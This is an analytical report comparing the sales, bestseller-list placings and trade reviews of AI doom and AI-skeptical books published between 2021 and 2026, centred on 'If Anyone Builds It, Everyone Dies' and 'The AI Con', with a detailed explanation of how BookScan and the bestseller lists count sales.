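# Skeptical and Doom Books About AI: Sales, Bestseller Lists and Reviews Compared

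## The two groups of books and how the book trade counts success

Between 2021 and 2026, two kinds of popular book about artificial intelligence (AI) competed for readers. Doom books argue that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Skeptical books argue that the industry exaggerates what AI can do or will soon do, and many treat the extinction warnings as part of the exaggeration. Both kinds are trade books, which publishers aim at general readers and sell through ordinary bookshops, unlike textbooks and monographs.

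The two closest rivals both came out in 2025. *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, appeared in May. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, followed in September. The book trade measures success in several ways that give different results, so which book did better depends a good deal on the measure used.

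### The titles

| Title and authors | Group | Published | Publisher, US list price | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Doom | September 2025 | Little, Brown, $30 | A superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, so the world must stop the work |
| *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | Skeptical | May 2025 | Harper, $32 | AI is less capable than its promoters claim, and the hype covers for surveillance, data theft and worse jobs |
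| *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker | Skeptical | April 2025 | Basic Books | Silicon Valley's visions of superintelligence, immortality and space colonies have no sound scientific basis |
| *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Skeptical | September 2024 | Princeton University Press, $24.95 | Some kinds of AI work and others, above all those that predict people's behavior, do not |
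| *Taming Silicon Valley*, Gary Marcus | Skeptical | September 2024 | MIT Press | Generative AI is unreliable, and citizens should press for regulation of the companies that oversell it |
| *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Erik Larson | Skeptical | April 2021 | Harvard University Press, $29.95 | Nobody knows how to program the kind of inference that general intelligence needs |
| *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao | Borderline | May 2025 | Penguin Press, $32 | OpenAI and its rivals extract labor, data and resources in the manner of empires |

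The doom group is smaller and is dominated by one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. People wrote the code of older software, but developers make current AI systems by training neural networks with billions of numerical weights that nobody can read. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers therefore cannot specify the goals of a superintelligent system, and that a system with goals they did not intend would take the resources people need to live. They want a worldwide halt to large-scale work on general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

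Two earlier books nearly qualify. Darren McKee made a similar case for lay readers in *Uncontrollable* (2023), but without a trade publisher, so its sales are poor evidence of how such books sell in bookshops. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, warned in *The Coming Wave* (2023) of disasters from AI and engineered organisms, but he worries mostly about what people will do with these tools, which puts the book outside the definition.

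The skeptical authors differ considerably in their views. Bender and Hanna reject the whole enterprise and, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The AI Con* (2025), distrust "AI doomers" as much as "AI boosters". Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, are milder and more technical. Publishers Weekly's review of *AI Snake Oil* (2024) retells one of their cases, about software that scores defendants awaiting trial. Its developers trained it on national data, and in Cook County, Illinois, where the crime rate is lower, it recommended jail for thousands of people who posed no threat. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts chatbots and is alarmed by the harm they already do. Becker criticizes Silicon Valley's whole picture of the future, including the extinction story. Larson, who wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, makes a philosophical argument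 about abduction, the step of guessing the best explanation for what one sees.

*Empire of AI* fits neither group well. Hao, a journalist, attacks the industry and its hype, so shops and reviewers often put the book beside *The AI Con*. But Penguin Random House describes it mainly as reporting on OpenAI that draws on Hao's sources inside the company and covers the firing and return of chief executive Sam Altman, the low-paid workers who clean up training data, and the energy and water that data centers use. A reader can accept all of it and still think AI is extremely capable. Its sales measure demand for criticism of AI companies, and adding them to the skeptical total without saying so would be a mistake.

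### How BookScan counts

Most public sales figures for American books come from BookScan, a service of the market research firm Circana. Retailers report the print copies they sell, and Circana totals them by title. Nielsen launched BookScan in 2001. Before that, publishers could see only their own sales, according to the publishing reporter Jane Friedman.

Circana, which sells the BookScan data, says it covers an average of about 85% of trade print books sold in the United States. In Publishers Weekly's *Independent Publishers Caucus Launches Bestseller List with ABA* (2026), Sanj Kharbanda of Beacon Press said coverage varies by title, from 60% of sales to 90% or more. If two books had each sold 10,000 print copies, coverage of 60% for one and 90% for the other would give the second a 50% lead in BookScan, even though their sales were equal. Kharbanda was promoting a rival kind of list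 at the time, so his range is better read as a rough outer limit than as a measurement. Still, it is a reason not to read much into small gaps between titles.

The larger omissions have to do with format. According to Friedman, BookScan leaves out e-books, audiobooks, library sales, subscription reading, foreign sales, and copies that publishers and authors sell directly. Circana tracks e-books and audio through a separate service, PubTrack Digital, but doesn't publish a combined total. If buyers of doom books choose e-books or audio more often than buyers of skeptical books do, or the reverse, relying on BookScan will bias the comparison, and readers can't detect the bias from the print figures.

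Few outsiders can look up a book's sales themselves. Authors can see their own figures free through Amazon, but a basic subscription costs about $3,000 a year and needs Circana's approval, which Friedman, who covers publishing, did not get. Unit figures for AI books therefore tend to become public only when a book sells enough to enter a published chart or someone with access shares the number. Figures for books that sell poorly mostly stay unpublished.

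Retailers that report to BookScan sold 762.4 million print books in 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Print Book Sales Rose Slightly in 2025*. In 2022 the BookScan analyst Kristen McLean counted a year of sales for each of the 45,571 new titles from ten large publishers, and Friedman reprints the result. About 66% sold fewer than 1,000 copies, about 12% sold 5,000 or more, about 7% reached 10,000, and 1% reached 50,000. A serious nonfiction book that sells 10,000 print copies in a year has therefore outsold more than nine in ten new titles from the biggest publishers, although the number sounds small to people outside the trade.

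### How the bestseller lists differ

Publishers Weekly, the American trade magazine, has the most transparent list. It ranks books by BookScan sales and prints the number of copies sold beside each rank. Its main hardcover charts cover only frontlist, meaning recently published titles, so older books that still sell well don't take places from new ones. For the week ended October 11, 2025, Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) listed 25 books. The top book sold 36,617 copies, the twentieth 6,188 and the last 5,041.

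Seventeen of those 25 books were in their first week on the chart. Debuts also drop quickly. James Cramer's *How to Make Money in Any Market* fell from third place to twenty-fifth in its second week, when it sold about a fifth as many copies as in its first. A weekly chart favors books that sell quickly. A book that sold 3,000 copies every week for six months would never have sold enough in one week to make the October chart, but its total of 78,000 copies would have been more than most debuts on that chart were likely to reach.

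The *New York Times* list carries more prestige and is much harder to check. Horowitz-Ghazi (2026), in *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists*, reports that the newspaper surveys tens of thousands of bookstores each week and keeps their identities secret. Patrick Healy, who oversees standards for the list, told Horowitz-Ghazi that the data cover most book sales in the country and that the staff analyze them so that the ranks reflect "organic demand". Since 1995 the newspaper has put a dagger beside titles when it detects bulk orders, in which one buyer purchases many copies. Older accounts of the method are partly out of date. Publishers Lunch (2017) noticed that the published methodology no longer gave independent shops extra weight and that e-books exclusive to Amazon had become eligible.

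In 1983 the novelist William Peter Blatty sued the *Times* because *Legion*, the sequel to *The Exorcist*, had spent only a week on its bestseller list despite strong sales. The newspaper argued that the list was editorial content protected as free speech, and it won. The literary agent Victoria Marini concludes in *The Myth of the Bestseller List* that all bestseller lists are stories first and arithmetic second. That is partly true of the *Times* but not of every list, since Publishers Weekly prints sales figures. A *Times* rank is good evidence of strong sales in a given week, but nobody outside the newspaper can convert it into a number of copies.

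The categories also differ. The *Times* has kept a separate list for advice and how-to books since 1984, whereas the October chart in Publishers Weekly mixed at least five cookbooks with memoirs and history. An AI book therefore faces fewer competitors on the *Times* hardcover nonfiction list, where the same sales can earn it a better rank. The *Times* also runs a list that combines print and e-books. A list's date can be later than the day it appears online. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale on September 16, 2025, and entered lists dated October 5 that were already online on September 25.

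*USA Today* ranks 150 titles in a single list that combines fiction, nonfiction and children's books, in print and digital formats. The list stopped in December 2022 after layoffs and returned in June 2023. At the relaunch, *USA Today* said it counted Monday-to-Sunday sales at chains, independents, mass merchandisers and online retailers "without editorial subjectivity". Self-published books are eligible (Hershberger 2023, *USA Today Bestseller List Returns*). A nonfiction title has to outsell romance novels to place well, so absence from this list is weak evidence of failure. Friedman considers the list less reliable since the relaunch.

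Independent bookshops have their own list, which their trade body, the American Booksellers Association, compiles from reports by hundreds of shops (*Indie Bestsellers*). The association's *Indie Bestseller List* page requires shops to report print sales only, for a week that runs from Sunday to Saturday. The list uses each shop's ranking of titles. As Publishers Weekly explains, a shop submits its top 40 fiction and top 40 nonfiction titles whether the leader sold ten copies or a thousand. A book that sells a few copies in very many shops can therefore beat one that sells heavily in a few cities or mainly on Amazon. In January 2026, after every title in the table had launched, the association and a group of small publishers added a separate list for independent presses.

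In Britain, the *Sunday Times* list uses figures from a separate service, Nielsen BookScan, so it resembles the Publishers Weekly charts more than the *New York Times* list. The newspaper has used these print figures since 1998, according to The Bookseller's *The Sunday Times names Stephen Hawking's A Brief History of Time*. According to *Bestseller charts*, a guide from the publishing-services company Troubador, the service covers more than 6,500 retailers. Nielsen BookScan's list of contributors includes the Waterstones chain, Tesco supermarkets and the shop at Kew Gardens. Neither the British nor the American count includes the other country's sales.

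The *Wall Street Journal* let its license for BookScan data lapse and printed its last bestseller lists in November 2023, partway through the period, Publishers Lunch reported. Of the books in the table, only Larson's could have appeared on those lists.

The American bestseller lists share much of their sales data, so a book that makes three of them in one week has not been confirmed three separate times. The booksellers' association lets its members send the same sales file to the *New York Times* and invites them to share it with BookScan. Agreement between the lists shows that the book sold across several kinds of shop, but it is weaker evidence of how many copies were sold than it seems.

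### What trade reviews are for

Trade reviews help booksellers and librarians decide what to order, usually before finished copies exist, while newspaper reviews help readers decide what to read. The four most important American trade review journals are *Kirkus Reviews*, *Publishers Weekly*, *Library Journal* and *Booklist*. *Publishers Weekly* posted its review of *The AI Con* on April 15, 2025, about a month before publication, and its review of *AI Snake Oil* in June 2024, three months before publication. Librarians especially rely on these reviews, and Kharbanda describes their struggle to build collections from unreviewed books.

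The Publishers Weekly reviews are structured to help shops decide what to order. They open with publisher, price, page count and ISBN, followed by a single paragraph of mostly summary, with a sentence or so of reservation and a closing line on who might want the book. *AI Snake Oil* "may not break new ground, but it gets the job done"; *The AI Con* will give AI skeptics "plenty of fodder". Neither line offers much criticism, but each gives a shop enough information to place an order. A journal can also mark a title with a star as a special recommendation, as *Booklist* did for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

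These short notices are better than long newspaper essays for comparing doom and skeptical books in one respect, because the same journal covers both kinds at about the same length and for the same purpose. A difference in how warmly it reviews them is therefore more likely to come from the books. The weakness of the notices is that their verdicts vary little, with most somewhere between polite and pleased.

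### What else could explain a difference in sales

The first possible explanation for a difference in bestseller-list success is the publisher. Five large companies dominate American trade publishing: Penguin Random House, HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster, Hachette and Macmillan. They held 83% of the places on the Publishers Weekly hardcover lists in 2025 (Publishers Weekly, *Ranking the Bestselling Adult Publishers*, 2026) and nearly 86% in 2024 (Publishers Weekly, *They Don't Call Them the Big Five for Nothing*, 2025). Each of the two lists has 20 places a week, so all other publishers shared about 350 of the 2,080 places in 2025.

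Little, Brown belongs to Hachette and Harper to HarperCollins, so the main pair is a fairly even comparison. Three of the five skeptical books, however, came from university presses. If *AI Snake Oil* sold fewer copies than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the reason might be its argument, or Princeton's smaller sales force and publicity budget compared with Hachette's. The 83% figure doesn't separate these explanations either, because large houses also pay the most for the books they expect to sell.

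The print run raises the same difficulty, because it is a forecast of demand that also helps create demand. A publisher decides the size of the first printing before the book goes on sale, partly based on shops' orders. A large printing lets shops stack copies on their front tables, but if the printing is small, they can run out in the week the author is on television.

The season in which a book comes out affects its rank more than the number of copies it sells. Publishers hold many of their biggest books for the autumn, which is why a single October chart had 17 new titles. *The AI Con* came out in May and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in mid-September, so equal ranks would not mean equal sales. The year of publication also matters. Larson's book appeared when few people had used a chatbot, so comparing its first months with those of a 2025 title mostly measures how famous AI became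 in between.

With one main title on the doom side, no statistical method can separate the appeal of the thesis from the appeal of the individual authors. Yudkowsky had written online about AI risk for two decades and already had an audience. Bender was well known for a 2021 paper that likened language models to "stochastic parrots", but Bender's earlier books were technical works on linguistics. Marcus and Becker had both written for general readers before, and Hao had covered the industry for the *Wall Street Journal* and *MIT Technology Review*.

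### Four questions for reading a review

Reviews are harder to compare than sales, since a critic can praise the prose and reject the thesis in one sentence. Four questions make them easier to set side by side:

1. What is the verdict? A reviewer may recommend the book, reject it, or recommend reading it while disbelieving it.
2. What is the frame, the angle from which the reviewer presents the book? It could be a warning, a debunking, a consumer guide or the creed of a sect.
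3. Does the reviewer discuss the argument or the authors?
4. Who is the reviewer, and does that person have a stake in the dispute?

The anonymous Publishers Weekly reviewer of *The AI Con* is favorable but complains that the narrative sometimes comes close to a string of anecdotes. The reviewer frames the book as a debunking, calling it a "scathing takedown" in the first sentence. Nearly all of the one-paragraph review describes the book's argument, and each author is identified by a job title.

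Two reviews can share a verdict but frame the book differently. A critic who calls a book a gripping warning and one who calls it gripping fanaticism both find it readable, but they attract different buyers. The fourth question matters more for AI books than for most, because the field is small and its members review one another's work. Becker reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *The Atlantic* and Marcus reviewed it for the *Times Literary Supplement*, when each already had a skeptical book of his own on sale.

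## Sales counts and bestseller ranks

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had the best-documented sales week of any book in either group. In its first week on sale, which ended September 20, 2025, it ranked 13th among hardcover nonfiction titles in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025). It was 8th on the *New York Times* hardcover list dated October 5, which is reproduced in The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025). It was also 7th on the newspaper's combined print and e-book list, according to a forum post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Shops that report to BookScan sold fewer than about 9,200 print copies in that first week, but probably more than 5,000.

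None of the five skeptical books has a documented place on a national bestseller list. *Empire of AI*, the borderline case, ranked 15th and last in *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) for June 15. No author or publisher appears to have released a sales total for any of the seven books.

| Title | Sales week ended | Print copies at BookScan shops | Publishers Weekly hardcover chart | *Times* hardcover list | Source |
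|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Sept 20, 2025 | Under 9,217; probably over 5,000 | 13th | 8th (7th on the combined list) | Publishers Weekly; The Bestseller Observatory; *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* |
| Same | Sept 27, 2025 | Under 3,694 | Outside top 25 | Outside top 15 | Publishers Weekly; The New York Times |
| Same | Oct 4, 2025 | Under 3,735 | Outside top 25 | No record found | Publishers Weekly |
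| *Empire of AI* | May 31, 2025 | Under 2,554 | Outside top 25 | 15th | Publishers Weekly; The New York Times |
| *The AI Con* | May 31, 2025 | Under 2,554 | Outside top 25 | Outside top 15 | Publishers Weekly; The New York Times |
| *More Everything Forever* | May 31, 2025 | Under 2,554 | Outside top 25 | Outside top 15 | Publishers Weekly; The New York Times |
| *AI Snake Oil* | None | No figure found | No place found | No place found | None |
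| *Taming Silicon Valley* | None | No figure found | No place found | No place found | None |
| *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | None | No figure found | No place found | No place found | None |

Every copy count in the table is a limit, not a reported sales figure. "Under 2,554" means that the last book on that week's chart sold 2,554 copies and this one sold fewer, possibly far fewer.

### Working out the first week

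The reprinted chart that places *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* 13th lists ranks but not copies sold. The full Publishers Weekly chart for the following week lists each title's sales for that week and for the year to date. For a new book, subtracting the weekly figure from the year-to-date figure gives its sales through the end of the previous week.

David McCullough's *History Matters*, also in its first week, placed 9th, four places above Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It had sold 15,205 copies by September 27, 5,988 of them in the latest week, so it had sold 9,217 by September 20. Yudkowsky and Soares's book must have sold fewer than that in its first week.

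That ceiling is approximate because Circana revises its running totals. The Publishers Weekly chart for October 4 implies that *History Matters* had sold 15,371 copies by September 27, 166 more than the earlier chart showed. Similar revisions added 1,250 copies to the total for Kamala Harris's *107 Days* and subtracted 150 from the total for Jen Hatmaker's *Awake*. These changes are all around 1% or less, so "about 9,200" is a safe figure for the ceiling.

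Sales figures for Jonathan Cahn's *The Avatar*, one place higher at 12th, narrow the range a little. According to Publishers Weekly, it sold 30,871 copies in the week ended September 6, 18,357 over the next two weeks combined, and 6,265 in the week ended September 27. If sales of *The Avatar* fell every week, it sold between 6,265 and 9,178 copies in the week ended September 20, so Yudkowsky and Soares's book sold at most 9,178 that week.

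The book two places below Yudkowsky and Soares's gives a rough floor for their sales in the week ended September 20. Joseph Nguyen's *Don't Believe Everything You Think* was 15th and sold 10,890 copies over the same two weeks, an average of 5,445 a week. Publishers Weekly's *Czech Mate* (2025), the magazine's commentary on the first of those weeks, gives some ranks but no sales figures, so it doesn't help split the total. But Nguyen's book sold steadily, with 6,719 copies in the week before the two-week period, 6,006 in the week after it and 5,336 in the week after that. It would be surprising if Nguyen's book sold far fewer than 5,000 copies in the week ended September 20, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book outsold it.

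A rough estimate of 6,000 or 7,000 copies fits both neighboring figures. Circana says it covers 85% of print sales on average, so even the maximum of 9,217 would mean only about 10,800 print copies across all American retailers.

The book missed the top 25 in its second and third weeks, when the 25th title sold 3,694 and 3,735 copies respectively. Adding these limits to the first week's gives a total of fewer than 16,646 copies by October 4. The true number was probably thousands lower, since a total near 16,646 would require sales just under the limit in all three weeks.

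A drop of that size was ordinary for a September debut. *The Biblio Diet* opened the same week with sales of about 22,000 copies and sold 4,332 the following week. Sales of Samin Nosrat's cookbook *Good Things* fell by nearly half, and sales of *History Matters* fell by about a third.

### Why 13th on one chart was 8th on the other

The two positions are from the same week and differ largely because the *Times* ranks advice and how-to books separately. Five of the 12 books above *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the Publishers Weekly chart were cookery, diet or self-help titles, as their subtitles show in the top ten that Publishers Weekly (2025) syndicated to newspapers.

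| Publishers Weekly chart | Book | *Times* hardcover list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Let Them Theory*, Mel Robbins | Absent (self-help) |
| 2 | *Poems & Prayers*, Matthew McConaughey | 1 |
| 3 | *Good Things*, Samin Nosrat | Absent (cookery) |
| 4 | *The Biblio Diet*, Jordan Rubin | Absent (diet) |
| 5 | *Confronting Evil*, Bill O'Reilly and Josh Hammer | 2 |
| 6 | *All the Way to the River*, Elizabeth Gilbert | 3 (by elimination) |
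| 7 | *The Bradshaw Family Cookbook*, Terry Bradshaw and others | Absent (cookery) |
| 8 | *The Book of Sheen*, Charlie Sheen | 4 |
| 9 | *History Matters*, David McCullough | 5 |
| 10 | *The Complete America's Test Kitchen TV Show Cookbook* | Absent (cookery) |
| 11 | *We the People*, Jill Lepore | 6 |
| 12 | *The Avatar*, Jonathan Cahn | Absent |
| Not eligible | *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt | 7 |
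| 13 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | 8 |

Removing the five advice titles from the frontlist chart moves Yudkowsky and Soares's book from 13th to 8th. Cahn's book is not on the *Times* list, which would lift theirs to 7th, but Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* moves it back to 8th. Haidt's book had already spent 78 weeks on the *Times* list, so it was too old for the frontlist chart. The books on both lists appear in the same order.

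Cahn's absence from the *New York Times* list is the one real puzzle. *The Avatar* topped the Publishers Weekly chart for the week ended September 6, with 30,871 copies sold at BookScan shops. First place on the *Times* list for the same sales week went to Christine Brown Woolley's memoir *Sister Wife*, which had sold 17,802. Cahn was also missing from the October 5 list and from the October 12 list, which included books with well under 5,000 BookScan copies, so an accident in a single week can't explain the absence.

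The *Times* may have put Cahn's book in another category, discounted some of its sales as bulk orders, or surveyed few of the Christian shops where he sells well. The published figures fit all three explanations. Whatever the reason, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have been 9th on the *Times* list, rather than 8th, if Cahn's book had been included.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote in its December 2025 fundraising appeal that the book reached "#7 on the nonfiction list" (MIRI, 2025), without naming the list. It must mean the list that combines print and e-books. The book also competed with paperbacks there, so its slightly higher rank suggests that the e-book sold at least respectably, but the rank is not enough to estimate how many e-books were sold.

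*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did less well at independent bookshops in the Midwest. It isn't among the 15 hardcover nonfiction titles on the regional booksellers' *Midwest Indie Bestseller List* (2025) for the week ended September 21. Mary Roach's *Replaceable You* was 2nd on that list, John Fugelsang's *Separation of Church and Hate* 4th and Randi Weingarten's *Why Fascists Fear Teachers* 12th, although Yudkowsky and Soares's book outsold all three nationally at shops that report to BookScan. Its buyers were evidently concentrated elsewhere, perhaps online or on the coasts, but one region's list isn't enough to tell where.

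### How few copies separate the ranks

On the list that the *New York Times* dated October 12, which covers the week ended September 27, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had gone. BookScan counts for the same week show how little it took to be there:

- *History Matters* was 10th, with 5,988 copies.
- Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine* was 11th, with 4,181.
- Steven Pinker's *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* was 12th but outside the BookScan top 25, so it sold fewer than 3,694.
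- Kevin Fredericks's *Successful Failure* was 13th, with 3,767.
- Hunter Prosper's *Stories From a Stranger* was 14th, with 3,922.

The gap between 11th and 13th place was 414 copies. The order at this level isn't reliable either. Pinker ranked above two authors who had outsold him at shops tracked by BookScan, and Prosper ranked below Fredericks despite selling 155 more copies. Fugelsang sold 4,920 copies and wasn't on the list.

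Lepore's *We the People* was 15th, the last place on the list. It was 32nd on the Publishers Weekly chart, too low for the chart to print its sales, but they can again be estimated by subtraction. The book had sold 12,185 copies by September 27, at most 9,217 of them in its first week, when it ranked below *History Matters*. It therefore sold roughly 3,000 to 3,700 in its second week. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may have missed the list by a few hundred copies or by 2,000.

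A place on the *Times* list meant sales of several thousand copies in a week. That is a lot for a book about AI but far fewer than the top sellers, such as Harris's *107 Days*, which sold 170,124 copies in its first week. One commenter under the forum post about the list had asked what a place on it could mean for a book with so few Amazon reviews.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ranked several places lower because it came out in the crowded autumn season. It placed 13th in its first week. If it sold between 5,000 and 9,217 copies that week, the same sales would have placed it between 3rd and 10th in the week ended May 31, 2025, when Publishers Weekly recorded far weaker sales below the top two books.

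### *Empire of AI* and the skeptical books

*Empire of AI* went on sale on May 20, 2025. It placed 15th on the *Times* list of June 15, which covers the week ended May 31, the book's second week on sale. That week it did not make BookScan's top 25, where the 25th title, Robin Wall Kimmerer's *The Serviceberry*, sold 2,554 copies.

Fourteen of the 25 books on the Publishers Weekly chart that week were missing from the *Times* list, most of them cookbooks, health books and self-help. The other 11 were on it, along with two older bestsellers no longer eligible for the frontlist chart. The last two places went to a history of the Second World War and to Hao's book.

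*Empire of AI* made the *Times* list in its second week with fewer than 2,554 BookScan copies, while Yudkowsky and Soares's book fell off the list in its second week with at most 3,693. The time of year could easily explain the difference, so it isn't evidence that *Empire of AI* kept its readers better.

First-week sales of *Empire of AI* are harder to determine. *To a Flame*, Publishers Weekly's commentary on that week's charts, doesn't mention the book. The next week's chart, however, prints each title's previous rank. Together with the commentary, which puts Robert Macfarlane's *Is a River Alive?* at 14th, those ranks account for all of the top 26 places except 7th, 18th, 21st and 24th. *Empire of AI* therefore either took one of those four places or finished below 26th. The 9th-placed book, Patrick McGee's *Apple in China*, had sold at most 8,289 copies by then, so *Empire of AI* sold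 no more than that in its first week unless it ranked 7th.

An earlier Penguin Random House description calls *Empire of AI* an "Instant New York Times Bestseller", a phrase publishers normally use when a book makes the list in its first week, which would be the list dated June 8. The publisher's 2026 description keeps the claim but drops "Instant", possibly just to make room for the prizes the book had won since. The only position that can be checked is 15th on June 15, so the book spent at least one week on the list, but the total is unknown.

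*The AI Con* was in roughly its third week by May 31. Like *Empire of AI*, it sold fewer than 2,554 copies that week, but it missed the *Times* list, which *Empire of AI* made. *Empire of AI* was therefore probably ahead that week by the newspaper's measure, though the margin is unknown. The first week would matter most for the comparison with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but no sales count for it has turned up.

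In the week ended May 31, the bestselling hardcover with AI in its title was Joseph Davis's *Coming Into View: How AI and Other Megatrends Will Shape Your Investments*. It ranked 7th on the Publishers Weekly chart with 5,594 copies sold, more than twice the most that either *The AI Con* or *Empire of AI* could have sold that week.

*Empire of AI* could have sold 2,000 copies a week through June, July and August without entering the BookScan top 25. That would total 26,000 copies, well above the most that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could have sold in its first three weeks. The weekly evidence shows only that Yudkowsky and Soares had a bigger documented launch week than any skeptical author. Nobody outside the book trade can say whose book has sold more since then.

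Several other books did well with neighboring subjects, and it would be easy to add them to the wrong column:

- Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus*, a history of information networks that ends in a warning about AI, was 2nd on the *New York Times* list of September 29, 2024. Harari was already famous for *Sapiens*, and the book's subject is much wider than human extinction.
- Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine* is an attack on technological culture in general.
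- *The Nerd Reich*, which reportedly entered at 3rd in 2026, criticizes Silicon Valley and belongs to neither group.
- Lepore's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* was 1st on the nonfiction list of September 4, 2026 in the Independent Publishers Caucus' *Independent Press* (2026) rankings. That list covers only independent publishers, so *The AI Con* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which both come from large groups, could never have appeared on it.

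### Totals, other formats and Britain

MIRI, the authors' institute, would be the most likely source for a total sales figure, but it hasn't given one. Its December newsletter (MIRI, 2025) calls the launch a success and cites the *Times* list, favorable year-end selections and praise from public figures. The fundraising appeal reports millions of views of the authors' interviews but not the number of copies sold.

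In the appeal, MIRI told donors that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book had brought in, and that it didn't expect the book to become a source of net income. It also quoted the authors' warning before publication that they would probably never "see a dime". These statements rule out a hit on the scale of *The Let Them Theory*, but they are consistent with either 15,000 or 60,000 copies sold, because MIRI disclosed neither the costs nor the income, and it wanted the book to raise an alarm more than to earn money.

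E-book and audiobook sales are unknown for all seven titles. On Apple Books, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has 78 customer ratings and *Empire of AI*, which had been out four months longer, has 85. These counts are weak evidence of sales because few buyers leave ratings and Apple sells few e-books compared with Amazon. Audible included *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in its list of the year's best, but the list gives no sales figures. Friedman suggests checking Amazon Charts, a ranking that includes Kindle and Audible sales and reading, to see whether a book is doing better outside print. No Amazon Charts position has turned up for any of these titles.

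Even less information is available for Britain. The British paperback of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is listed at £12.99, with a publication date of September 17, 2026. The shop description calls the book an instant *New York Times* bestseller and mentions no British list. Publishers seldom leave out a *Sunday Times* ranking, so the hardcover probably didn't make that list, but this is an inference from a blurb. No sales figure for the paperback was available.

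### How these figures compare with other new books

A widely shared statistic has distorted what people expect a book to sell, by setting a baseline so low that almost any book in a shop window would look successful. During the 2022 trial over Penguin Random House's attempt to buy Simon & Schuster, a government lawyer said that half of the 58,000 titles published in a year sell fewer than a dozen copies. Friedman repeated the figure at the time and has since called it the most consequential reporting mistake of her career.

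Willison, in *No, Most Books Don't Sell Only a Dozen Copies*, passes on an explanation from the writer Lincoln Michel of how such numbers go wrong. A count of one year's sales for every book in the BookScan system includes old titles that now sell a trickle, some of which were bestsellers decades ago. Kristen McLean's count of new titles from ten large publishers avoids this problem. Its full breakdown is:

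| Print copies sold in 52 weeks | Titles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 163 | 0.4% |
| 50,000–99,999 | 320 | 0.7% |
| 20,000–49,999 | 1,015 | 2.2% |
| 10,000–19,999 | 1,572 | 3.4% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 2,518 | 5.5% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 9,863 | 21.6% |
| 12–999 | 23,419 | 51.4% |
| Under 12 | 6,701 | 14.7% |

The books near *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the chart suggest that it sold more than 5,000 copies in its first week. If so, it sold more in that week than about 88% of these titles sold in a year. It very likely passed 10,000 copies within its first few months, which would put it in the top 7%. Reaching the top 3% or so would have taken 20,000 copies, and it can't have sold that many by October 4, when the available sales evidence ends.

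A book can get heavy press coverage and still sell fewer copies in its first week than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Friedman reports that a much-discussed memoir by Lindy West sold 1,800 print copies in its first week, and that the literary agent Anna Sproul-Latimer thought this wasn't bad for the trade. Yudkowsky and Soares's book probably sold about three to five times as many in its first week. At the other extreme, *The Let Them Theory* sold more than 2.8 million print copies in 2025, according to Publishers Weekly. At that average rate, it took little more than a day to sell the most copies that Yudkowsky and Soares's book can have sold in its first week.

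*The AI Con* comes from HarperCollins, one of McLean's ten publishers, so the table is a fair comparison for it. But a book that sold 2,000 copies in the last week of May and one that sold 200 would both be missing from the published charts, and over a year they could end up several bands apart in the table. The comparison is less suitable for *AI Snake Oil*, *Taming Silicon Valley* and *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, because McLean left out university presses. Sales of 5,000 copies would mean more for a university press than for HarperCollins.

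## Pre-order campaigns and ready-made audiences

The first-week sales of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* included orders readers had placed since mid-May. MIRI, the authors' institute, spent the summer asking for pre-orders. The skeptical authors also had followings, but much less is recorded about how they used them.

### How pre-orders raise a book's rank

A shop can't count a pre-order as a sale until the book comes out. It ships all its pre-orders on publication, and they normally enter the sales figures in the same week as copies sold off the shelf. Compilers of bestseller lists then rank the book by its combined sales for that week.

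Take two imaginary books that each find 8,000 buyers in ten weeks:

| | Pre-orders | Week 1 sales | Each later week | Total after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pre-orders | 0 | 800 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Half the buyers pre-order | 4,000 | 4,400 | 400 | 8,000 |

Of two books that sell the same number of copies overall, the one without pre-orders would never come near a national list. The one with pre-orders would have had a fair chance in the week ended September 27, 2025, when the book in last place on the *New York Times* hardcover list sold roughly 3,000 to 3,700 copies at BookScan shops. If it made the list, its publisher could print "bestseller" on the paperback.

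The *Times* counts weekly sales from Sunday to Saturday, according to an Esquire article excerpted by beSpacific. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale on a Tuesday, so its first weekly total combined five days of ordinary sales with four months of pre-orders.

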